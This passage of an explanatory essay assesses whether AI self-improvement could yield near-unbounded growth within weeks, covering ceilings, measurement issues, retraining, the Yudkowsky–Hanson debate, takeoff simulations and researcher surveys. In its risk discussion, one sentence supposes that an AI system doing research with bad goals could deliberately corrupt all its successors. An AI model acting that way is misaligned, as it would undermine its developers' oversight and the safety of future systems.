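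Generation times cause a separate problem. Suppose that in the four-year example no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings are unaffected. They take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so after 46.5 months computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. At 48 months, when the original process reaches infinity, computers are 64 times as fast.

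After the fifth doubling, speed doubles 12 times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096, every year. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant percentage rate. The one-month limit on doubling time makes the result finite instead of infinite, but progress is still fast by any normal standard.

Ord thinks such a floor is very likely. The shortest feedback loops might take seconds, as when an AI system redesigns its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But the system would soon run out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same. Improving the main phase of training takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI could greatly shorten many of these loops, but each probably has some minimum length. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues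 (2026) add that experiments which can't be simulated accurately have to run in real time. Sandberg (2018) notes that communication and sensing already operate at the physical limits of speed, though they could still carry more information.

Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, the pace approaches machine speed, generation times shorten, and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, progress levels off at a ceiling. This sequence assumes that each round improves A by a fixed proportion. If later rounds brought larger proportional gains, growth could stay super-exponential after the generation time stopped falling, until progress neared the ceiling.

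### How far away the ceilings are

If each generation takes some minimum time, how far growth goes depends mainly on the ceiling. Ord lists several possible ceilings, from limits in the AI system that starts the process to limits on intelligence itself. Growth would stop at the lowest one the system could not get past.

The starting system may be unable to improve itself for long. Solomonoff reported that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and that Lenat had failed to get Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself. Today's systems have got further, since they already contribute to AI research, but there is no established way to predict where a particular system would stall.

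Training data could be the next limit. New text is running short, and Genewein and colleagues warn that training on model-generated data can make current systems worse. Ord points out that much human knowledge, especially about context and physical skills, was never written down, so even a very intelligent system could lack it.

Even the best possible neural network may also have a limit to what it can do, and no one knows how far away that limit is. Genewein and colleagues give some theoretical reasons to think that the current approach could go well beyond human level. For example, training a large model to predict data can be seen as approximating an ideal method of prediction. But they describe these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive, and note that current models still struggle with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

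The limits on computing are better understood. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much further "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it) can grow.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room for growth | Main basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 12 orders of magnitude | comparison with human learning |
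| Chip technology of the current kind | 2 orders | an Epoch AI estimate of about 200-fold |
| Any chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | 6 orders | the minimum energy needed to erase a bit |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | 5 orders | available solar power |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | 14 orders | the Sun's total output |

Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. If a basic calculation involves about ten erasures, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Current chips do about 10^13, so their efficiency could improve by a bit more than six orders of magnitude. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. The energy supply also limits how many chips can run. AI chips use perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, so Forethought assumes that their share could grow a hundredfold.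 It also assumes that solar power could increase the total supply about 3,000-fold. Using more energy than the Sun provides would mean spreading to other stars, which Ord notes would be slow.

Software matters most for the strong claim, because it can improve without waiting for new chips, and its ceiling is much harder to estimate. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning uses about 10^24 calculations, and guessed in March 2025 that GPT-6 would need 10^29 to train. If a calculation in the model is about as useful as one in the brain, software could improve by five orders of magnitude by learning as efficiently as people do. It could also become more efficient than people, because the brain evolved under biological constraints and people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for this, based on an estimate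 by Davidson and Houlden, for a total of nine to fifteen.

The estimates range from a billionfold to a quadrillionfold, and Forethought calls the work a rough research note. The assumption that calculations in a brain and in a model are equally useful is little more than a placeholder. Sandberg also thinks gains from better algorithms are hard to predict or put a limit on. So physics doesn't rule out near-unbounded growth in the finite sense, but that isn't evidence that AI would achieve it. Forethought says progress could slow long before it reaches the physical limits, for example because of diminishing returns.

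The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Genewein and colleagues discuss a mathematical model of this limit called AIXI, an agent that considers every hypothesis about the world that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It updates these weights as it learns and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No other agent can do better on average across all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more. No computer can run AIXI. Algorithms can approximate it, but the simplest ones need very rapidly growing amounts of computing to keep improving steadily.

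Even the best possible reasoner would not be all-powerful. Ord notes that it would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Genewein and colleagues list other limits, including the speed of light and problems that no computer can solve. They admit that we can't tell from these limits whether a superintelligent system could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing. An explosion could also stop far below these limits, so Ord warns against assuming that its end product would be perfectly rational.

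### What is growing

A trillionfold gain in effective compute doesn't make an AI system a trillion times as intelligent. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in effective compute might bring exponential growth in capabilities, linear growth, or something in between. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a trillionfold gain, or about 40 doublings, would add about 180 points if the relationship held so far beyond the data. That is roughly eleven times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. It would be a very large improvement, but it sounds much less like unbounded growth than a trillionfold gain does.

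The choice of scale matters less for whether growth is singular (reaches infinity by a finite date) than for whether it is super-exponential. If a measure A reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date, but A can grow super-exponentially without its logarithm doing so. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Researchers looking for singular growth will get the same answer from any of a set of similar measures.

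However, some measures of the same ability are not similar. Ord's example is an AI system that becomes more reliable, which can be measured by the average time between failures or by the percentage of correct answers. Suppose the system does one task an hour. If it gets 90 per cent right, it fails about once every 10 hours. At 99 per cent it fails about every 100 hours, and at 99.9 per cent about every 1,000. If it reaches 100 per cent on a certain date, the time between failures becomes infinite, while the percentage of correct answers rises by only a fraction of a point.

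Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, meaning that the infinity comes from the choice of measure and nothing physically impossible has happened. For example, Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates would remove it.

METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of the kind METR tests, of any length, with perfect reliability. It might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at creative work, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing. Algorithmic efficiency, the usual A in models of the loop, could mislead in the same way. Unlimited efficiency would give an AI system unlimited effective compute, but Ord doubts that this alone would be enough in fields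 where nobody can reliably score the answers.

Unbounded growth is impossible by definition if ability is measured by the Legg-Hutter score. The score, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who helped write *From AGI to ASI*, is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, weighted towards simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score, so other systems can approach that score but not exceed it. Someone who predicts near-unbounded growth therefore has to say what will grow. A prediction about efficiency can be true even if a broad measure of ability rises only modestly.

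### What measurements can settle

Testing for singular growth is also difficult because the blow-up integral covers every level of A up to infinity, but researchers can only observe the levels that AI has reached so far. In the earlier process with an m of 1.2, A grows about a thousandfold in the first 5.8 months. If the pattern continues, A reaches infinity less than two months later, but if the growth rate stops rising at 5.8 months, A doubles about every eight days and always stays finite. Even perfect measurements from the first 5.8 months would be identical in the two cases.

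Ord gives another example, in which AI improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. In the standard model, a rising growth rate means that A will reach infinity in a finite time. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never reaches infinity. Low returns now don't rule out singular growth either, because returns could be much higher later.

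Cases like these lead Ord to think that limited measurements cannot settle whether an explosion is under way. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence of an explosion and an elasticity below 1 as some evidence against it. He also recommends looking at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time could fall. Governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main phase of training and later training on tasks whose results are easy to check.

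This uncertainty is about the most extreme kinds of growth, but Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. Capabilities could advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. People would have less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones replaced them. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a far larger lead in capability, which could encourage a winner-take-all race. If AI systems were doing the research, one with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

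Solomonoff had a similar worry about his finite estimate, in which the scientific community grew a hundredfold. He asked his readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, rockets, nuclear weapons, lasers and large computers all arriving in a single year. He wrote that society had had many years to decide how to use nuclear energy and had not done very well.

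## Whether it could happen in weeks

AI could improve enormously in a few weeks only if the self-improvement loop repeated many times in that period and each cycle still brought a large gain. Most of the loops that produce better AI take months or years to complete. Some are quick, but the improvements they can produce may run out before AI has improved that much.

### What eight weeks would require

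Total growth over eight weeks depends on the length of each round, the gain it brings and whether the gains last.

| Length of a round | Rounds in eight weeks | Gain per round | Total growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two weeks | 4 | doubling | 16-fold |
| two days | 28 | doubling | 268 million-fold |
| two days | 28 | 10 per cent | 14-fold |
| two days | 28 | 100 per cent at first, then half the previous gain each time | 4.8-fold |

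Short rounds achieve little if each brings only a small gain or if the gains fade. In the last case, most of the growth comes in the first four rounds, and even infinitely many rounds would not increase the total more than about 4.8-fold.

Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and they equate a thousandfold increase with a jump the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A tenfold gain in eight weeks would be 6.5 times the recent pace. A millionfold gain in eight weeks would be 39 times that pace, with a doubling every 2.8 days. For eight weeks of progress to use up all twelve orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for software, the pace would have to be 78 times the recent one, with a doubling every 34 hours.

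Davidson and colleagues think effective compute might, in theory, eventually double every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace. For software, some improvements to a trained model take only a day to put in place and test. For hardware, their example is the fruit fly. An egg becomes an adult in about a week and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so the number of fly brains can double in about a day. A fly's brain can't run any program, as a chip can, so this is only weak evidence about chips. Even at a doubling a day, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take about six weeks. For that much growth to happen within weeks, the self-improvement loop would have to reach its theoretical top speed within about two weeks and stay there.

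### How long each loop takes

The slowest loop is chip production, because a new chip factory takes years to build. Better chip designs spread faster. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about a year to print as many AI chips as already exist. They base this on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling every 12 months. A developer could get enough new chips for one large training run sooner if a larger share of the output went to that run.

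Software is quicker to improve, but its main loop, pretraining a leading model, still takes about three months, or more according to GovAI. Post-training, which follows, takes much less time, and changes to the scaffold, the software around the model, are the quickest.

| Loop | Time for one round at present | Rounds in eight weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip production | years | none |
| Chip technology | about a year to match the existing stock | none |
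| Pretraining | three months or more | none |
| Post-training | as little as a day for some changes | up to 56 |
| Scaffold | as little as seconds | a very large number |

Only the last two loops can repeat many times in eight weeks, and both work on an already trained model. A better scaffold may help a model use tools, keep notes or check its answers, but as Ord warned, such gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same.

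Post-training has more room for improvement. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that selected techniques applied after pretraining improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, that is about 8 to 18 months of ordinary progress. If AI systems found gains of this size in a few weeks, that would be an intelligence explosion by the milder definition. The strong claim requires gains many times larger, but the estimate covers only techniques that people had already found. AI systems might find better ones, and much of reasoning models' ability comes from post-training, so nobody knows where this loop would stop.

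The order in which developers work makes the gains more likely to run out early. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to begin with the quickest improvements and then move on to slower ones. The average round would then get longer just as the easy gains disappeared. AI could offset this by shortening the slower rounds. Even in the fastest of their three scenarios, the software explosion takes months. It spans at least six orders of magnitude and improves technology so much that chip production also speeds up.

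They consider a takeoff in minutes, hours or days very unlikely because computing power is limited and training takes three months. They add that even under very aggressive assumptions, takeoff lasts months in an earlier model. The same reasoning also counts against a takeoff in weeks, though less decisively.

### Retraining from scratch

Pretraining would block a very fast explosion if every improvement required a new three-month run. Tom Davidson concluded in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it, because companies can use better algorithms to shorten training.

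If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, a company can use as much computation as before to get a better model, or train an equally good one in half the time. Davidson's middle estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, and the sixth doubling goes entirely into halving the length of the training run. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 per cent longer. If one doubling were enough without retraining, retraining would raise the number to two, so the delay is proportionally greatest in the fastest scenarios, which the strong claim depends on.

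Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models that start when AI has just automated AI research and progress is about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The models calculate how long capabilities would take to reach infinity, though in reality they would reach some limit before then.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
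| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the spreadsheets, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, compared with only 20 per cent longer in the theoretical analysis. This is because the theoretical analysis assumes that companies have gradually shortened their training runs as progress sped up, whereas the spreadsheets assume that full automation arrives while runs are still long. Retraining therefore causes the longest delay when automation is sudden.

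The table gives a duration of weeks in only one case, which requires very favourable returns and no retraining. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when AI automates research. He considers a faster explosion much more plausible if runs have already shrunk to a month or less by then. He adds that post-training and more efficient ways of running models might bring large enough gains for a faster explosion without a new model.

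Cutting a 100-day training run to a week looks feasible. It would use up a factor of about 14 in efficiency gains, or a little under four doublings, which is small compared with twelve orders of magnitude. But the company would have to make those gains before the eight weeks began or spend part of the eight weeks on them. Week-long runs also allow at most eight new models in eight weeks, so each would have to be more than 30 times as efficient as the last to cover all twelve orders of magnitude.

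### Yudkowsky's case for speed

The argument that self-improving AI could advance very quickly is older than modern AI companies. In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world over weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

Yudkowsky's main reason was that an AI able to rewrite its own code would get better at improving itself. Human scientists have accumulated knowledge for centuries, but with much the same brains. Evolution produced better brains, but they did not make evolution faster. A self-improving AI would have neither limit. Yudkowsky thought its progress would most likely either stall or keep accelerating, because a pace that people could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns of just the right strength.

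The standard growth model only partly supports this last point, because it allows many intermediate speeds near its threshold. In the earlier worked example, a millionfold gain took seven months on one side of the threshold and more than eight years on the other, and neither is close to weeks or hours.

Yudkowsky gave a longer argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are roughly three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. He reasoned that if each further gain in intelligence had been much harder for evolution to find than the last, progress towards human intelligence should have slowed, and the fossil record shows no clear sign of this. So the returns to improving a mind's design may not diminish steeply. The paper also drew on chess programs and economic growth. Davidson and Houlden note in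 *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that Yudkowsky's conclusion about duration was very broad, since he said the explosion might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

Evidence from evolution bears on whether the loop could accelerate, but it is little help in estimating how many days a round of AI research takes. Yudkowsky also expected speed because a new AI might have far more computing power available than it needed to run. This part of his case has held up well. According to GovAI, once AI systems match experts at research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The workforce could therefore expand almost at once, but its experiments and training runs would have to share the same chips.

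### Hanson's and Christiano's replies

Hanson also thought growth might become extremely fast. He pointed out that the world economy once took hundreds of thousands of years to double. After the invention of farming it took about a thousand years, and since the Industrial Revolution it has taken about 15. Another change of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would grow 16-fold in eight weeks.

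Hanson disputed that one project could do this alone. He thought progress comes from many small innovations in different places that firms buy, copy and combine. A firm that improves its own tools still depends on thousands of other firms for everything else, and its rivals soon learn from its improvements. He also thought that intelligence consists largely of accumulated knowledge rather than a few deep insights into how minds work. Knowledge takes a long time to gather, so a small team with a clever design would be unlikely to overtake everyone else in a few weeks.

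The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. His main argument was that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone builds one that is extremely good at it. Many people will want to use the mediocre version, so the world will already be changing quickly when the better one arrives.

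Christiano also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, so this ability could appear abruptly once it became useful for survival. AI developers do select for useful abilities at every stage, so they should get them more gradually. This argument weakens the evolutionary evidence for a sudden jump but doesn't exclude one, because a method might work poorly until some missing part is in place.

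A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could still end very fast. An economy that doubles in four years, and later in one year, might then double in months or weeks. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what would come before the fastest period. If Christiano is right, a burst of progress within weeks would follow years of obvious disruption, and governments would have more warning.

Since then, leading AI systems have come from companies with very large budgets, and GovAI describes the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. That fits Hanson's and Christiano's expectations better than the idea that a small project would suddenly leave everyone behind. AI systems also became moderately useful for AI research before they could do it alone, as Christiano expected. For example, METR found a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, with people still in charge.

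The evidence on the nature of intelligence is more mixed. Today's systems learn from a huge amount of human writing, which supports Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But the same general training methods produce systems that can program, translate and prove theorems, so a few design ideas have achieved more than he suggested they would.

Davidson and colleagues add that the latest language models in early 2025 were arguably at human level by the standards of the older debate, yet superintelligence had not followed. This counts against the expectation that a machine would pass quickly through the human range. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's central argument, which concerns an AI that can do the work of improving itself, because nobody has yet observed what happens after AI takes over all of that work.

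### How Davidson and Houlden model the speed

More recent forecasts use simulations instead of these general arguments. Davidson and Houlden model a company that has just automated all its AI research. In their model, 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They assume that computing power then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons.

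The simulations draw four quantities at random from these ranges.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra labour on the pace, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the ceiling has a uniform distribution. The others are log-uniform, which means, for example, that a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Here p is the number of times the pace doubles when labour doubles, and r already allows for a shortage of computing for experiments. Each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next by:

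2^(p × (1/r − 1))

At the median values, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last. The model also lowers r by a fixed amount at every doubling, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and progress then begins to slow.

The median for r depends on a series of judgements. Davidson and Houlden begin with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision, double it because better training also makes AI systems more capable, and raise it to 4 to account for post-training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns are likely to worsen by 2030. Each step is reasonable, but together they make the median very uncertain. The initial speed-up is also a judgement.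 Surveys of a few researchers suggested 10-fold to 28-fold, and a simple economic model gave 15-fold, but Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative.

They report results in years of recent overall progress, and assume that half of that progress came from software and half from more computing. An 8-fold speed-up in software is therefore a 4-fold speed-up overall. At that rate, the first eight weeks would bring about seven months of ordinary progress. A 32-fold software speed-up, the top of the range, would bring about two and a half years of progress in the same eight weeks, not counting any further acceleration.

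| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years' worth | 57 per cent | 41 per cent |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18 per cent | 12 per cent |

A version that includes retraining changes these figures by at most two percentage points. That version assumes training runs halve in length whenever the pace of progress doubles, so it leaves out the case in which full automation arrives while runs are still long. Davidson and Houlden think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast, but they don't expect it to reach 30 times without a major change in how people build AI.

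There is no figure for weeks, but the table sets upper limits. Any simulation with ten years of progress in eight weeks also has at least ten years of progress in four months, so the chance of ten years in eight weeks is at most 12 per cent in this model. By the same reasoning, the chance of three years of progress in eight weeks is at most 41 per cent. Both limits apply only after full automation and with no human delays.

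The limits also depend on the ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them accepted that uncertainty about the software ceiling is much wider than the simulations allow, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. They also set the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing at exactly 1, an important assumption that favours their conclusion because it means abundant AI labour never runs into a hard limit on the pace of research. If the true value is lower, the fastest outcomes become less likely.

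GovAI's paper describes a slower path to a similar speed. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. That would compress years of progress into months, but five weeks would still bring only about a year's worth of progress at today's pace, not many orders of magnitude.

### *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model

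*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, forecast faster progress. Davidson and Houlden report its median as eight months from a superhuman coder to an AI researcher far better than any human, and five more months to superintelligence in every field. They roughly convert this to ten years of progress in 13 months. Their own model gives about a 20 per cent chance of progress faster than that.

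*AI 2027* used a different method. Its forecasters listed milestones and estimated how long human researchers would take to get from each to the next without help from AI. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each stage. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes research 100 times as fast, the step takes about five weeks. The forecasters estimated that a superhuman AI researcher would speed up software progress 417-fold, so individual stages could be very short. But they estimated only a 5-fold speed-up from a superhuman coder, which made the earlier part of the process much slower.

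The forecasters later built a more detailed model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments, is central to it. Once AI has automated coding, a shortage of computing for experiments limits what more coding can add, so the fastest takeoffs usually require taste to improve quickly enough to sustain acceleration by itself. With the median settings, taste does not improve that quickly, and each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17 per cent they do so at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

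The model also includes growth in computing power, so a takeoff can continue even when taste alone would not sustain it. Lifland's estimates cover the period from an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff, to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

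| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than one year | 26 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Less than three years | 43 per cent | 60 per cent |

He raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production, and because companies with plenty of AI labour could choose research that needs less computing. Kokotajlo also shifted some probability towards faster takeoffs, but he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on the timing of AI milestones. He suggested that a later takeoff might be extremely fast, because far more computing power would have accumulated by then.

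AI Futures Project gives no probability for a takeoff within weeks. It says that at the fast end of its simulations, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months. Lifland's 30 per cent would include a takeoff of eight weeks as well as one of eleven months.

The AI Futures Model's precision can also mislead. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for having 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's own. Changing one of the 33, which controls whether the growth of METR's time horizon speeds up, can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This criticism is mainly about when automation arrives, but the same uncertainty affects the model's estimates of takeoff speed. Earlier automation goes with faster takeoffs in the model, partly because the forecasters built in a link between how quickly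 coding and taste improve.

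## What probability the claim deserves

Forecasts of takeoff speed assume AI has already automated some or all of AI research, so they don't give the probability of the strong claim. To estimate that probability, a forecaster would also have to judge whether this automation will happen, whether the self-improvement loop will then sustain itself, and how far growth will go.

### Multiplying the parts

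Suppose a forecaster chooses the values in this table, which are illustrations and not estimates.

| Part of the claim | Probability, given the parts above | Probability of everything so far | Final result if this part were certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI research eventually becomes automated | 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| The loop sustains its own acceleration | 40 per cent | 36 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
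| Growth continues through many orders of magnitude | 30 per cent | 10.8 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
| It takes weeks | 10 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 10.8 per cent |

The product is about 1 per cent. Each value after the first is conditional on the earlier parts being true. Given automation, the forecaster thinks the loop has a 40 per cent chance of sustaining itself and, if it does, there is a 30 per cent chance of very large growth, so the chance of both is 12 per cent. If someone asked for the chance of very large growth without mentioning the loop, the forecaster might say 12 per cent. Multiplying that by 40 per cent again would count the doubt about the loop twice and reduce the final result from 1.1 to 0.4 per cent.

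Halving any of the values halves the result, but some have much more room to rise than others. Being certain of automation would raise the result only to 1.2 per cent, while being certain that such growth would take weeks would raise it to nearly 11 per cent. The result therefore depends far more on the length of each round of research than on whether automation happens.

On these values, an intelligence explosion in the milder sense is much more probable than 1 per cent, because it does not require growth to span many orders of magnitude or to happen within weeks. It might not even require a self-sustaining loop.

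The 1 per cent is the probability of near-unbounded growth, not of a catastrophe. If such growth had a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the chance of a disaster by this route would be about 0.2 per cent. The total risk from AI could be much higher, because slower progress can also end badly.

### How multiplication goes wrong

Almost any event looks improbable if a forecaster divides it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of 11 per cent, and twenty give 1 per cent. People are often reluctant to assign any step 97 per cent, but twenty steps at 97 per cent give 54 per cent. Later steps also tend to become more likely once the earlier ones have happened. If AI had already improved a thousandfold on fixed hardware, for example, many of the usual doubts about bottlenecks would have proved wrong, so a forecaster should be more confident about the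 next thousandfold improvement.

A forecaster can also underestimate the probability by considering only one route. In the table, the loop has to sustain itself without new hardware. Suppose that, if it fails, there is a 30 per cent chance that better chips later restart the acceleration. Suppose growth then has a 30 per cent chance of going very far and, because making chips is slow, only a 5 per cent chance of doing so in weeks. This second route adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.2 per cent, to the total.

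The opposite mistake is to leave out steps. A detailed story about a company that automates its research in spring and has a superintelligence by summer can seem more likely than its least likely part, but no story can be more likely than any of its parts. Writing down the steps is a good way to avoid this mistake, provided that the forecaster keeps the list short and looks for other routes to the same outcome.

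### What AI researchers said about an explosion

The best-known survey on the subject comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, 15 per cent of the people contacted. According to AI Impacts, each participant received one of three related questions about an intelligence explosion, so each question had only about 300 answers.

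For one question, respondents judged how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The other questions were about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrives. That term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

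| Question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60 per cent | 41–60 per cent | 41–60 per cent |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| The same within 30 years | 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
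| The same within 30 years | 50 per cent | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect a rapid acceleration but thought it a substantial possibility. Respondents disagreed widely, though. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, 12 per cent thought the argument "quite likely" to be correct, 17 per cent "likely", 21 per cent "about even", 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely".

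These answers are easy to misreport. The Future of Life Institute writes that 53 per cent of respondents in 2023 thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50 per cent likely. But the "about even" answer covered 41 to 60 per cent, so some of those who chose it may have meant less than 50. The argument also applies only if AI does nearly all research, and a respondent could accept the argument while doubting that this will ever happen.

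None of the questions asked about near-unbounded growth or a timescale of weeks. The closest asked whether AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence. If near-unbounded growth followed within weeks of that point, AI would certainly be vastly better than humans two years later. So a respondent who gave the two-year outcome a 10 per cent chance could not consistently give such rapid growth a higher one, and would presumably give it a much lower one.

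### Later interviews and forecasts

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, about a milder acceleration. Both groups estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. When told to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18 per cent, while the experts' stayed at about 20.

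A threefold acceleration falls far short of the strong claim, since eight weeks at that pace would bring less than six months of ordinary progress. The forecasts predate the twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, which would probably lead some participants to raise their answers.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of AI achieving recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

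Both groups had reasons to be biased. Some participants said that companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress and that investors reward exaggeration. Others said that academics who discuss an explosion may be taken for cranks. The interviews help explain why researchers disagree, but the sample was not random and the results don't provide a probability.

Definitions make a large difference too. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 26 per cent said that recursive self-improvement already existed, and only 3 per cent said that it never would. The poll defined it as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human involvement. This definition does not require rapid or near-unbounded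 growth, so the answers are little guide to the strong claim.

### Human-level AI and extinction are different questions

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence, or roughly human-level AI, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060. In the survey a year later, that date was 2047. The median answers to the separate questions about an explosion did not change. Researchers expected powerful AI much sooner, but were no more confident that it would lead to an explosion.

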